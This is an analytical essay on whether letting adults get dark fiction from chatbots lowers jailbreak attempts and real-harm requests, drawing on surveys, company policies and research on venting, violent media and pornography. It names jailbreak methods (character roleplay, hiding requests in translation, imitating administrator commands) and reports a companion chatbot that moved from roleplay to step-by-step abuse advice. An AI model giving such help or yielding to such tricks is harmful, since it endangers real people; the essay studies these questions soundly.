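# Whether Permissive Fictional Outlets Reduce Harmful Misuse Attempts Against AI Systems

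## What the question asks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT decline some requests, often including those for violent or sexual fiction. Suppose an adult writing a war novel asks a chatbot for a bloody field amputation scene, and the chatbot replies that it cannot write graphic violence. The novelist can reword the request, perhaps by calling the scene medical history, until the chatbot writes it. She can also take the chapter to another service with looser rules, or give up.

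Some people think the company should have let her have the scene. One reason they give is an empirical claim that adults who can get dark fiction openly will stop attacking a chatbot's safeguards and make fewer harmful requests. Opponents expect that allowing such fiction will attract people with bad intentions, make abuse look normal, or let people disguise requests for real help with a crime as fiction.

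The novelist is invented, but people much like her exist. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. Of the 834 who answered a question about refusals, 351 had met at least one. Of the 338 who said how they responded, 231 (about two in three) had tried to get the output anyway. They cited entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information about equally often. One respondent had been writing a book that needed "a gory scene". Grosse and Ebert did not ask what people had requested, so the share who wanted fiction is unknown.

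A *refusal* is when a model declines to do all or part of what a user asks. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024) describes draft rules, published by OpenAI in May 2024, in which the model apologized and declined when asked for a steamy story about two people on a train. The later version of those rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), recommends answering the same request with a story that has plenty of tension but no explicit detail. For a user who wanted explicit detail, that is still a partial refusal.

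A *jailbreak attempt* is a user's attempt to get output that a model has refused or should refuse under its rules, whatever the motive. Grosse and Ebert use the term about as broadly, but because it sounds criminal, they wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better. Common methods include asking the model to play a character, hiding the request inside another task such as translation, and imitating an administrator's command. The first method complicates the question because some users want the fiction itself, while others use it as a disguise to get something else.

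A *fictional outlet* is permission for adults to have a model write stories or roleplay with violent, sexual or otherwise dark content. In roleplay, the user and the model take turns speaking as characters. The word "outlet" implies that people have urges they need to release, but a company can grant the permission without believing this.

### Attempts, requests and harm

Permissive fictional outlets could change the number of jailbreak attempts, the number of *real-harm requests* (requests whose answers would help to injure, exploit or defraud actual people), and how much harm people actually suffer. Each of these can change without the others, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating a fall in one as a fall in all three.

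Suppose a service records 1,000 jailbreak attempts in a month, 900 by people who want dark fiction and 100 by people who want help with fraud or stalking. The company then permits the fiction. The people who want it no longer need a jailbreak, so the count falls to 100, a drop of 90 per cent, even though users want the same things as before. This is *reclassification*, a fall in counted violations that comes only from changing the rule. Now suppose 30 newcomers, who have heard that the service is lax, also try to get help with fraud. Attempts are still down by 87 per cent, but real-harm requests are up by 30 per cent. The count could also rise without anyone being worse off, if users test the new boundary out of curiosity.

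Some requests for real harm need no jailbreak. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, and concedes that a thief could use the second answer. The company regards that as misuse by a person and can act against the account. The problem is larger on a permissive service. In a test that 1News (2025) published, a roleplay on the companion app Nomi went in less than 90 minutes from depicting abuse to giving step-by-step advice on committing it. The only barrier that the tester described getting past was an age check, which took a false birth date and a throwaway email address. A service that refuses little will record few jailbreak attempts, however much its users misuse it.

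Harmful requests also don't always correspond to actual injuries. Many people who ask for something harmful never act on it, and a person who is refused may find the same help elsewhere and go ahead. Tools built for make-believe can also be used to cause serious harm. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, describes an American stalker who set up chatbots on two roleplay platforms to impersonate a former friend. The bots talked with strangers about sex and invited them to the friend's house, and some drove there. Both platforms let users design sexually explicit characters, so the stalker may never have had to get around a refusal.

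### Which content the argument covers

The central fact in that case was that the woman was real. An invented character cannot be humiliated, blackmailed or tracked down, and most people who favour looser rules draw the line between invented and real people. Joanne Jang of OpenAI told Michigan Public that users should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allow, and that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question, period". (A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person.) By contrast, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, flooded the social network X with images that undressed people, including minors, and TechSpot reports that some regions banned the chatbot in response. That episode may be evidence about permissive rules for images, but it is poor evidence about stories with invented characters.

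The question involves minors both as users and as characters. The outlet is for adults only, and OpenAI has separate principles for under-18s, one of which is to "treat teens like teens". As for characters, OpenAI allows no sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real", the only category its rules forbid in every circumstance. According to OpenAI's page on the subject, its usage policies also ban child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated". But McGlynn and colleagues found roleplay platforms that list underage characters among their standard options. A case for letting novelists write battle scenes does not settle whether fictional material could keep someone at risk of abusing children from doing so, which is a separate dispute with its own evidence.

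The remaining distinction is between depicting a crime and giving usable instructions for it. A story can describe a drug laboratory vividly without including anything that would help someone make the drug. OpenAI forbids methamphetamine recipes with exact quantities, temperatures and durations in any context, including fiction. Stated intent also matters. Under the same rules, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but must refuse the same calculation to someone who says he is buying explosives. McGlynn and colleagues draw a similar line between "chatbot-enabled" abuse, where the model helps a user harm somebody, and "chatbot-simulated" abuse, where it acts out the abuse in roleplay. They object to both, but only the first is a real-harm request.

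So the outlet argument, in the form worth testing, covers adults who ask for depictions of invented adult characters. This includes the amputation scene, a murder narrated by the murderer, and explicit sex between two fictional people. It also includes roleplay of sexual violence between invented adults, which is where opponents object most strongly. It excludes sexual images of real people, sexualised minors, and working instructions for a crime, even when presented as fiction.

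OpenAI's own rules don't allow all of this. OpenAI classes erotica and extreme gore as sensitive content, which a model may produce in artistic, scientific, historical and similar contexts. As written, that exception should cover the novelist's scene, but the train story shows how narrow it can be in practice. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests in September 2026, and there was no launch date for the "adult mode" that OpenAI had announced a year earlier.

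### The two positions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for permission mainly on grounds of liberty. When the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, among others, criticized his plan to allow erotica, he answered that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. In remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted, he compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films. His stated principle was to "treat adult users like adults". None of these remarks is about misuse, so one could agree with all of them and still think that permission would have no effect on real-harm requests.

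Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, came closer to a harm-reduction argument, which accepts a risky activity and tries to make it safer. She saw serious risks in AI pornography, but told Michigan Public that it was better for OpenAI to offer a legal version "with safety in mind" than for people to get it from open-source models built without such care. Her point rests on *displacement*, in which activity moves from a place that blocks it to one that doesn't. Her argument holds even if nobody's appetite shrinks, as long as the alternative is worse. The claim that opens this dispute depends on a stronger effect, *substitution*, in which a person uses the permitted thing instead of the harmful one. Neither Altman nor DiResta asserted that in those remarks.

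On the other side, Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, told Michigan Public that "the harm may outweigh the benefit". She expected bad actors to seize on image and video tools quickly. She thought text was less direct and less invasive, though a fraudster might use it in a romance scam. Fortune reported that companies that embraced sexual AI content early on ran into legal trouble and "harmful abuse", which gives her worry some support. But those cases don't show how many abusers the permission attracted and how many would have misused any capable model.

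McGlynn and colleagues make the fullest version of the normalisation argument. They write that a model that plays along with a simulated rape can desensitise the user and let him rehearse abuse, and that its tendency to agree keeps the scene going where another person might have objected. If they are right, some users will show *escalation*, seeking something harmful that they would not otherwise have sought. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has extended the worry to political violence. He takes the popularity of sex chatbots as a warning that terrorist chatbots "could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", a line that GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, singled out as strange. Both arguments are forecasts about what roleplay can do to a user, without a measured rate at which it does so.

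Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of his New York Times essay, he recalls a text-based roleplaying game that ran on the company's models. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd", and some of the scenes involved children or violent abduction. Sometimes the AI had started these scenes, which makes it harder to infer users' wishes from chat logs. Adler was worried about users' intense attachment to chatbots, not erotica itself. He saw that attachment as a danger to the users themselves, and it would not show up in a count of jailbreak attempts.

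Altman's comparison with films also depends on a disputed view of what a chatbot is. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues treat a conversation with a chatbot as engagement with a fictional character. They compare it with novels and video games, looking for differences in, for instance, how much the creator controls the experience and what kind of engagement each medium invites. Unlike a film, a roleplay changes in response to what the user types, and McGlynn and colleagues expect it to feel more real than ordinary pornography for this reason. How much one can learn about chatbots from decades of research on films and pornography depends a good deal on who is right.

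That research makes up much of the evidence, and most of the rest is also indirect. Psychologists have run experiments on venting, violent media and pornography, but not on people making requests to a chatbot. Economists and criminologists have tracked crime rates, a measure of harm to people, as pornography and violent films became easier to get. Surveys and chat logs offer evidence about why users try to get past refusals. Policy changes at AI services and the companies' own misuse figures come closest to the question, though reclassification could distort any of these counts. No published trial appears to have given dark fiction to one group of adults, withheld it from another and compared what each group later requested.

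OpenAI seems to think more research is needed. When it shelved adult mode in March 2026, it said it would first do "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Academic research is also limited. McGlynn and colleagues went through more than 2,300 studies and found 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half of those concerned a single companion app, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

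## How fiction could lower or raise misuse

Allowing dark fiction could change people's behaviour in several ways at once, some of them in opposite directions. A company that loosened its rules and then saw jailbreak attempts fall would not know from the drop alone which of these effects caused it. But most of them would show up differently in its records, so describing those differences helps tell them apart.

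### When only the count changes

Suppose a service records 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month, 6,000 of them for adult fiction. The company then permits such fiction, and 4,800 of those attempts (80 per cent) stop. The rest continue because some users haven't heard about the new rules and others want scenes that the rules still forbid. The monthly total falls by 48 per cent, to 5,200.

Suppose also that 300 of the original attempts were requests for help with real harm, such as stalking or fraud, and that there are still 300 after the change. Reclassification alone would then have nearly halved the number of jailbreak attempts and nearly doubled the harmful share, from 3 per cent to almost 6. The company could truthfully announce the fall, and a critic could truthfully announce the rise.

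A company could check for this by applying the old rules to random samples of conversations from before and after the change. If about as many conversations as before would have broken the old rules, and the number of real-harm requests hasn't changed, then only the counting has changed. A fall in real-harm requests among the same users would suggest that more than the counting had changed. Reclassification alone might still help the company catch misuse, because reviewers who no longer have to read 4,800 attempts to get love scenes would have more time for the 300 real-harm requests, but it wouldn't make anyone less inclined to attempt misuse.

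### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, as with tea and coffee. They call them complements if people buy more, as with printers and ink. Chatbot users usually pay the same for a murder scene as for a recipe, but refusals make dark fiction harder to get, and trying may sometimes put an account at risk. Permitting it removes the extra effort and the risk. If people then make fewer real-harm requests, dark fiction was a substitute for them, and if they make more, it was a complement. It could easily be a substitute for one person and a complement for another, in which case the company running the chatbot would see only the net result.

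*Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2008) presents a model of this kind for the cinema. People choose between a strongly violent film, a mildly violent one, a non-violent one and some other social activity, such as drinking in a bar. Each choice adds to the level of violence at its own rate. If α is the violence that one more viewer of a violent film adds, and σ is what the same person would have added at the bar, then selling one more ticket changes violence by α − σ. Even if the film makes its viewers somewhat more aggressive, total violence falls as long as α is less than σ. The full model has separate rates for people with more and less taste for violent films, and weights them by their share of the audience.

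Substitution therefore doesn't depend on *catharsis*, the idea that expressing or watching aggression reduces the urge to act on it. Catharsis would make α smaller, and psychologists have tested whether it exists, but the difference can be negative without it. The model also helps explain why laboratory and real-world studies can find opposite effects. In a typical experiment, psychologists show some people a violent clip and others a harmless one, so nobody in either group is at a bar. Dahl and DellaVigna compared days on which many or few Americans chose to see violent films, and found fewer assaults when the audiences were large.

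The effect of allowing fiction on a chatbot depends heavily on what the fiction replaces. σ is about zero for someone who would otherwise have written the same scene in a word processor, since no harmful requests are replaced, but high for someone who would have spent the evening asking how to follow an ex-girlfriend. The effect also depends on who uses the fiction. Dahl and DellaVigna argue that people prone to violence are over-represented in the audience for violent films, which magnifies the films' effect, good or bad. To show substitution, a company would need to find that people who had made real-harm requests before the rules changed used the new fiction and then made fewer such requests, compared with similar people whose rules stayed the same. If the fiction appealed only to people who had never asked for anything harmful, it could not replace any harmful requests.

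Part of the effect of films on assaults may come from the time they take up. People can't get into street fights while they are sitting in a cinema, which Dahl and DellaVigna call "voluntary incapacitation". Roleplay can also fill an evening, but a cinema keeps its customers in one place for two hours, generally without alcohol, while a person in a roleplay can open another tab. If time were the explanation, requests for help with real harm should fall while people are busy with fiction and should not rise afterwards. Dahl and DellaVigna looked for a later rise in assaults and found none on the following Monday and Tuesday, or over the next three weeks. A chatbot company could check its logs for a similar rise in harmful requests. If those requests only moved from Saturday to Monday, the fiction would have delayed misuse without reducing it.

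### Wanting what is forbidden

Another argument for permission is that refusals provoke people. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the standard version of this idea in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He argued that when people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened or taken away, they experience *reactance*, "a motivational state directed toward reestablishment" of the freedom (as restated in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, Mazis 1975).

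According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), the theory applies only when a person knows about a freedom and feels able to use it. An outright ban eliminates the freedom, while pressure or persuasion only threatens it. People can then restore the freedom directly, by doing the forbidden thing, or indirectly, by encouraging or watching others do it. Some underage American students took the direct route when they drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People may also turn hostile towards whoever imposed the limit, and may find the forbidden thing more attractive. For a chatbot user, the direct route would be a jailbreak, and the indirect one might be posting the jailbreak for others.

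Brehm's conditions suggest that permission would help most with users who already expect it. A ban on violent scenes takes a freedom away from a user who has been writing them for months, but very little from someone who never expected a chatbot to write them. Brehm also predicted stronger reactance when nothing else meets the same need, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that few researchers have tested this. If he was right, a novelist with three other chatbots should be less provoked by a ban than one who depends on a single service.

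Mazis tested reactance theory outside the laboratory after the county that includes Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates on 1 January 1972. Interviewers asked 76 women there, and 45 in Tampa, where the products were still legal, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most. The Miami women rated it higher, as the theory predicts. But they had since been washing with the replacements, and Mazis conceded that if these were worse, the old detergent might have looked better by comparison.

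He therefore put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly removed phosphates from all its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying their usual brand, while 44 had to switch. The two groups rated the banned detergents about equally, but the switchers rated their replacements lower. For stain removal, for example, they gave 6.1 out of 11, against 7.4 from the women who had kept their brand. The main reaction was therefore dislike of the replacements, with no sign of extra desire for the banned detergents. However, the women had already liked their old detergents, which left little room for ratings of the banned products to rise. Some other households smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties or had hoarded it before the ban.

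If chatbot users react the same way, a refusal to write a bloody scene will mostly make them resent the sanitised version and the company behind it. Two experiments fit this, although neither tested reactance. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people received a question and an invented motive for asking it, then rated a chatbot's reply. They preferred a full answer whether the motive was innocent or malicious. Among replies that withheld something, general information without usable details did best, cutting negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 599 participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were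 rare, but not when they were frequent. The chatbot in this study refused because it lacked reliable information, not because of a content rule. A company might therefore get some of the benefit by refusing less often and more gracefully, without permitting everything. Neither team measured whether people tried again after a refusal.

If users who regained access to fiction also stopped making unrelated misuse attempts, that would support reactance, because it would suggest those attempts were acts of defiance. Reactance would lose support if the unrelated attempts continued as before. Permission could also backfire, because allowing explicit scenes gives users a new freedom that a refusal of slightly more extreme content would threaten. Allowing fiction is unlikely to have much effect on requests for help with serious crimes, since being refused a sex scene gives a user no obvious reason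 to attempt fraud.

### Learning to get round refusals

A person who learns a jailbreak to write a love scene may later use it for something else. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, documented something similar in China, which blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Daily users in their sample fell by about half. The remaining 53 per cent kept using Instagram through virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country. These networks also gave access to every other blocked site, and downloads of Facebook and Twitter rose. Almost 80 per cent of the accounts that new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but within a day or so the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

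Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". People wanted to keep looking at photographs, and the tools they used to get around the block also gave them access to much else that was blocked. Hobbs and Roberts distinguish this from reactance because it didn't require anger about the block or curiosity about what the government was hiding. They mention that Dutch policymakers used the same reasoning when they let coffee shops sell cannabis, hoping to keep its buyers away from dealers in harder drugs. The argument for fictional outlets is similar. If novelists can get their scenes openly, fewer will visit the forums where people trade jailbreaks, and fewer will have a working jailbreak to share.

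According to Hobbs and Roberts, the effect should be strongest when a block is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. Chatbot users seldom risk more than their accounts, but many can find dark fiction on another service, so they have less reason to evade a block. A jailbreak is also less general than a private network. A jailbreak that produces a gory scene may fail on a request for weapons instructions, and developers can disable it.

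The Chinese case also involves imposing a restriction, and lifting one wouldn't simply reverse its effects. People who already know how to evade refusals will still know after the rules change, so the benefit should appear mainly among people who join later. If fewer of them ever attempt a jailbreak, including for purposes other than fiction, that would be good evidence for this mechanism. If forums stay just as busy, their members probably have other reasons for being there, such as testing the technology.

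### How permission could add misuse

Escalation is easy to confuse with *habituation*, in which a person reacts less to material as he gets used to it and may want something stronger. He could go from stories about a stabbing to stories about a massacre without ever wanting to hurt a real person, which would not be escalation. Increasingly extreme stories would be rather weak evidence of habituation, because plots tend to get darker as they go on. To show escalation, researchers would have to find requests for help with real harm that began after the fiction did, and began more often than among similar people without access to it.

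That comparison is difficult, as research on e-cigarettes illustrates. Young people who use e-cigarettes are more likely to smoke later, which could reflect escalation or a "common liability", meaning that the same traits or surroundings lead people to both. *Association of quarterly prevalence of e‐cigarette use with ever regular smoking*, an analysis of young adults in England from 2007 to 2018, raises the possibility of a common liability and concludes that any gateway into smoking is probably smaller than earlier estimates. Similarly, someone already drawn to cruelty might try violent roleplay and later ask for help with stalking, without the roleplay having caused the request.

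Permitting more fiction can also raise misuse by attracting new users who already intend harm. In that case, the increase should come from accounts opened after the announcement, while older users behave as before. If the new users misuse the service no more often than existing ones, misuse has risen because the service has more users. Some new users will have moved their harmful requests from another chatbot, so misuse can rise on the company's service while the total across all services stays the same.

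Finally, someone who wants real help with a crime can present the request as part of a story. A model can't always tell, because the same words can express an innocent or a malicious motive, as the paired examples used by Zheng and colleagues illustrate. A rise in the number of stories containing usable instructions would be evidence that this is happening, and reviewers could look for it without guessing users' intent.

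### Where the balance tips

The central disagreement, between substitution and escalation, comes down to a short sum:

change in real-harm requests = −sD + eF

Here D is the number of harmful requests a month from people who might accept fiction instead, and s is the share of those requests that fiction diverts. F is the number of people who start using dark fiction because it is permitted, and e is the chance that the fiction leads one of them to make a harmful request they would not otherwise have made that month.

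In an example with invented figures, D is 100, s is 0.2 and F is 50,000. Fiction then prevents 20 harmful requests a month and causes 50,000 × e. These are equal when e is 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004, or one new user in 2,500. Permission reduces real-harm requests if e is below that rate and increases them if it is above.

So if fiction harmed just one in every 2,500 new users, it would do no good overall, because it reaches so many people who were never going to ask for anything harmful. The true rate could be one in a million, so this doesn't prove the pessimists right, but the question is hard to settle with a survey. At the break-even rate, a survey the size of Grosse and Ebert's, with 906 people, would on average include fewer than one person harmed by fiction, even if everyone in it had taken up the fiction. The break-even rate also depends on the other guesses, and falls to one in 10,000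 if fiction diverts only 5 per cent of the harmful requests.

Public-health researchers have made a similar calculation for e-cigarettes, which may help smokers quit but may also lead young people to start smoking. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* simulated the American population of 2014 and estimated a net harm. *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products*, a comparison of such models, reports that the simulation had e-cigarettes leading 2,070 more adults to quit and 168,000 more young people to become smokers. It criticises the simulation for assuming that only smokers who had tried to quit in the past year would switch, an assumption that makes D in the formula too small.

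D can also be too small if it leaves out people who never start. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* counts among the beneficiaries people who would have taken up smoking but took up vaping instead. The equivalent for chatbots is someone who would have started making harmful requests next year but never does because fiction was enough for him, and he won't appear in any count of current offenders. In contrast, an estimate of e based on a simple correlation will be too high if common liability explains part of the correlation.

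The formula counts requests rather than injuries, and it also leaves out people who arrive already intending harm. In the example, 25 harmful requests from such newcomers would outweigh the 20 that fiction prevents, even if e were zero.

### Sex, violence, fraud and weapons

The value of s varies with the kind of misuse, because fiction can replace a harmful request only if it satisfies the same want. Sexual fiction has the best chance, since a person looking for arousal may be content with a story about invented adults. But someone who wants a humiliating image of a particular classmate wants it because she is real, so an invented character would not be a substitute. The same is true for the stalker who set up chatbots to impersonate a former friend.

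The effect of violent fiction depends largely on whether the person wants excitement or has a grievance. A battle scene may satisfy someone who wants excitement. It's less clear what a revenge story does for a man who is furious with his neighbour, and the two sides disagree about whether he will feel he has had his revenge or use the story to rehearse it. Most people who enjoy violent stories have no harmful request to divert, so the only way fiction could change their risk of misuse is by escalating it.

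A fraudster wants money, and a thriller about a con artist doesn't give him any, so s is close to zero and substitution has almost no effect on the sum. There is also little reason to think that reading about fraud turns many people into fraudsters, so e is probably tiny too. If permitting such fiction changes the number of fraud requests, it more likely does so by attracting new users, giving fraudsters cover or changing how many people know a working jailbreak.

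Someone who seriously wants a weapon needs instructions that work, so a story without them is useless to him. A vivid scene in a bomb-maker's workshop might satisfy someone who is merely curious, but curious people are not the main danger. Counting all harmful requests equally also ignores differences in severity. If allowing such fiction prevented 20 requests for help with petty harassment but caused one competent attempt to build a bomb, the total would fall by 19, while the expected harm might well rise.

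## Laboratory experiments on venting, violent media and pornography

Many people expect a fictional outlet to work by catharsis, relieving the urge to act. Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer gave the idea its modern form in the 1890s, when they argued that an injured person must discharge the resulting emotion, for instance through revenge. Their followers came to see anger as pressure that builds until the person releases some of it or explodes. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s, usually by insulting students and then giving them something to hit.

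### Venting anger

Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, angered 600 American college students by returning their essays on abortion with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" The students believed that another participant had written this. A third then hit a punching bag while looking at a photograph of their supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another third hit the bag while looking at an athlete and thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for two minutes. Everyone rated their anger and played a reaction game in which they could blast the critic with noise, choosing its volume and length.

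The students who pictured their critic while punching ended up the angriest, although catharsis theory predicts they would be the calmest. They averaged 29.8 on a scale from 15 to 75, against 27.3 for those who thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who sat quietly. They also gave the most noise. Bushman found that they scored about 0.3 standard deviations (*d*) higher than the students who sat quietly on both anger and noise. If one person were drawn at random from each of these two groups, the puncher would be the more aggressive about 58 times in 100.

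Bushman compared venting to using gasoline to put out a fire, a broader claim than his figures support. His experiment shows that punching a bag while brooding was worse than doing neither, but it can't separate the effect of punching from the effect of brooding, because no group thought about the critic without hitting anything. The students who thought about fitness hit the bag more often than the brooders (128 blows on average, against 112), yet they were not significantly angrier or more aggressive than the students who sat still. Bushman may have missed a small difference, since he calculated that he needed 400 people in each group to detect a small effect reliably, and he had 200.

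An earlier experiment that Bushman describes is closer to chatbot use because it involved writing. Students imagined that a professor had treated them unfairly. Some then spent 20 minutes writing about their feelings, while others wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of the local post office. Those who wrote about their feelings were angrier afterwards. By analogy, a man angry at his neighbour may stay angry if he has a chatbot write about revenge on someone just like the neighbour, while a story about a battle between invented armies might distract him. This is only a guess, since the students were not writing fiction.

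Believing in catharsis doesn't seem to make it work either. In earlier work, Bushman and two colleagues gave people a message claiming that aggressive action is a good way to relax and reduce anger, or one claiming the opposite. Readers of the first message were keener to hit a punching bag. In a second study, people read one of the messages, hit the bag and then had a chance to behave aggressively. Those who had read the pro-venting message were more aggressive. A company that advertised violent roleplay as a way to release bad urges might attract people with such urges without reducing the urges.

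*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled the results of 154 research reports covering 10,189 participants. It compared activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, with activities that excite it, such as running or kicking a bag. The calming activities reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. The exciting ones had an average effect of −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.13 to 0.09. Punching or kicking things showed a slight average reduction of 0.13, but this came from only seven results and could easily have been chance.

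These averages are evidence against catharsis, but they don't show that letting off steam usually makes people angrier. Exciting activities raised anger and aggression by 0.26 standard deviations in laboratories, just short of statistical significance, but lowered them by 0.17 in schools and other everyday settings. The activities made students angrier and non-students less angry. The everyday studies also included activities such as physical education classes and ball games, so the setting was not the only difference. Kjærvik and Bushman found considerable publication bias and outliers in this part of the research. Publication bias distorts the average because researchers are more likely to publish some results than others.

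The evidence for calming activities also has weaknesses. When researchers had deliberately provoked people first, the reduction was only 0.22, and the confidence interval just reached zero. Participants reported feeling much better after calming activities, but the improvement was small and not statistically significant when parents, teachers or others rated them. The averages for calming and arousing activities also don't give an estimate for chatbot stories, because a slow murder mystery may relax a reader and a fight scene may excite him.

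### Violent media and games

*Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression in children and adults*, a meta-analysis covering television, films, games, music and comics, found that exposure to violent media was associated with more aggression, contrary to the theory that such media provide catharsis. Short-term effects were larger in adults, and long-term effects were larger in children. If that pattern carried over to chatbots, an outlet limited to adults would mostly have brief effects, though these could still be enough to lead someone to type a harmful request.

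Other psychologists doubt that violent games affect behaviour much. A reanalysis of the research behind a 2015 report by the American Psychological Association found negligible links between violent games and aggressive behaviour, small links with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger ones with desensitisation. Desensitisation, like habituation, is not in itself escalation. The reanalysis also found that weak methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the effects, particularly in experiments. Neither camp's analysis found the fall in aggression that catharsis predicts.

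### Pornography and sexual aggression

Two American government commissions shaped the debate about pornography. The first concluded in 1970 that sexually explicit material had no antisocial effects. The second, under Attorney General Edwin Meese, concluded in 1986 that pornography caused sexual violence against women, although two of its members criticised its findings. Ferguson and Hartley (2009), in *The pleasure is momentary…the expense damnable?*, reviewed the research since then and broadly agreed with the first commission. They considered the evidence of harm slim and inconsistent and concluded that it was time to discard the idea that pornography increases sexual assault, but they did not claim to have shown a cathartic effect.

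However, *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were somewhat more likely to have been sexually aggressive. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* (Saqib and Davidson, 2023) describes this association as small, and stronger for verbal than for physical aggression. It was also weaker in studies that followed people over time, which are better at showing whether the pornography use or the aggression came first.

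Ferguson and Hartley then did their own meta-analysis, *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020). They found no good evidence linking non-violent pornography to sexual aggression, and a weak correlation for violent pornography. They could not tell whether violent pornography made men more aggressive or aggressive men sought it out. Hartley's university, UTSA (2020), described this in a press release as "no connection" between pornography and sexual violence, which leaves out the weak correlation.

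The largest of these analyses, *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2022), had the opposite result. It combined 166 studies with 124,236 participants and measured the link as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The correlation was 0.25 for violent sexualised media and 0.15 for non-violent sexualised media. Squaring these figures gives the share of the differences between people that exposure can account for statistically, about 6 and 2 per cent. A link of this size would matter for a habit shared by millions if exposure is the cause, but it wouldn't help much in predicting what any one person will do.

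The disagreement comes partly from what each team included in its average. Wright and colleagues looked at acts of sexual aggression in the general population. Ferguson and Hartley also included laboratory experiments and studies of whole populations, which suggested that sexual aggression was lower where pornography was easier to get. Burnay and colleagues covered sexualised media more broadly, including games with scantily dressed characters, and counted aggressive thoughts and attitudes as well as behaviour. Men agreeing more with a hostile statement about women can therefore raise the average in their analysis, but would not count as an act of aggression in the analysis by Wright and colleagues.

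The teams also looked for different kinds of bias. Burnay and colleagues found no undue influence from publication bias or outliers on their results. Ferguson and Hartley rated study quality and found weaker evidence of harm in studies that followed more good practices. They also found larger effects in studies with citation bias, which they treated as a sign that the researchers had expected a particular result. Both findings could be correct, because researchers might publish every study they run but design them to favour the answer they expect. The dispute extends to games. PsyPost's *Sexualized video games are not causing harm to male or female players* describes another meta-analysis, by Ferguson and other colleagues, that found no link between sexualised games and misogynistic views.

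A small average effect could hide a large effect on a few people. Ferguson and Hartley point out that both sides of the debate expect pornography to most affect people already inclined to sexual aggression, whether by calming them or making them more aggressive. Saqib and Davidson describe a survey of 2,927 men in which heavy pornography use was associated with more sexual aggression among those who were both hostile to women and drawn to sex without commitment. A study of 102 students in Los Angeles found something similar. But researchers who followed two groups of Croatian adolescents over time found that pornography had no effect on sexual aggression at any level of risk.

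In their own survey of 412 North American men aged 17 to 25, Saqib and Davidson found that those who used pornography to manage their moods, for instance when bored, depressed or sexually frustrated, were more likely to report having been sexually aggressive. This fits poorly with catharsis theory, since these men were using pornography in much the way that is supposed to reduce aggression. But it is weak evidence that pornography made them more aggressive. Unhappy men might be more likely both to use pornography this way and to be aggressive, and the survey can't show how the same men would have behaved without pornography.

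Realism may matter too. *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, another survey, found a stronger link between the two in men who thought pornography was realistic. It found no significant link among men whose friends largely rejected myths that excuse rape, however realistic they found the material. McGlynn and colleagues expect roleplay to feel more real than ordinary pornography, which would make the link with realism worrying. But someone who has written half of a scene may be less likely to mistake it for a guide to what women want. Surveys about videos can't show which of these matters more.

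### What laboratories leave out

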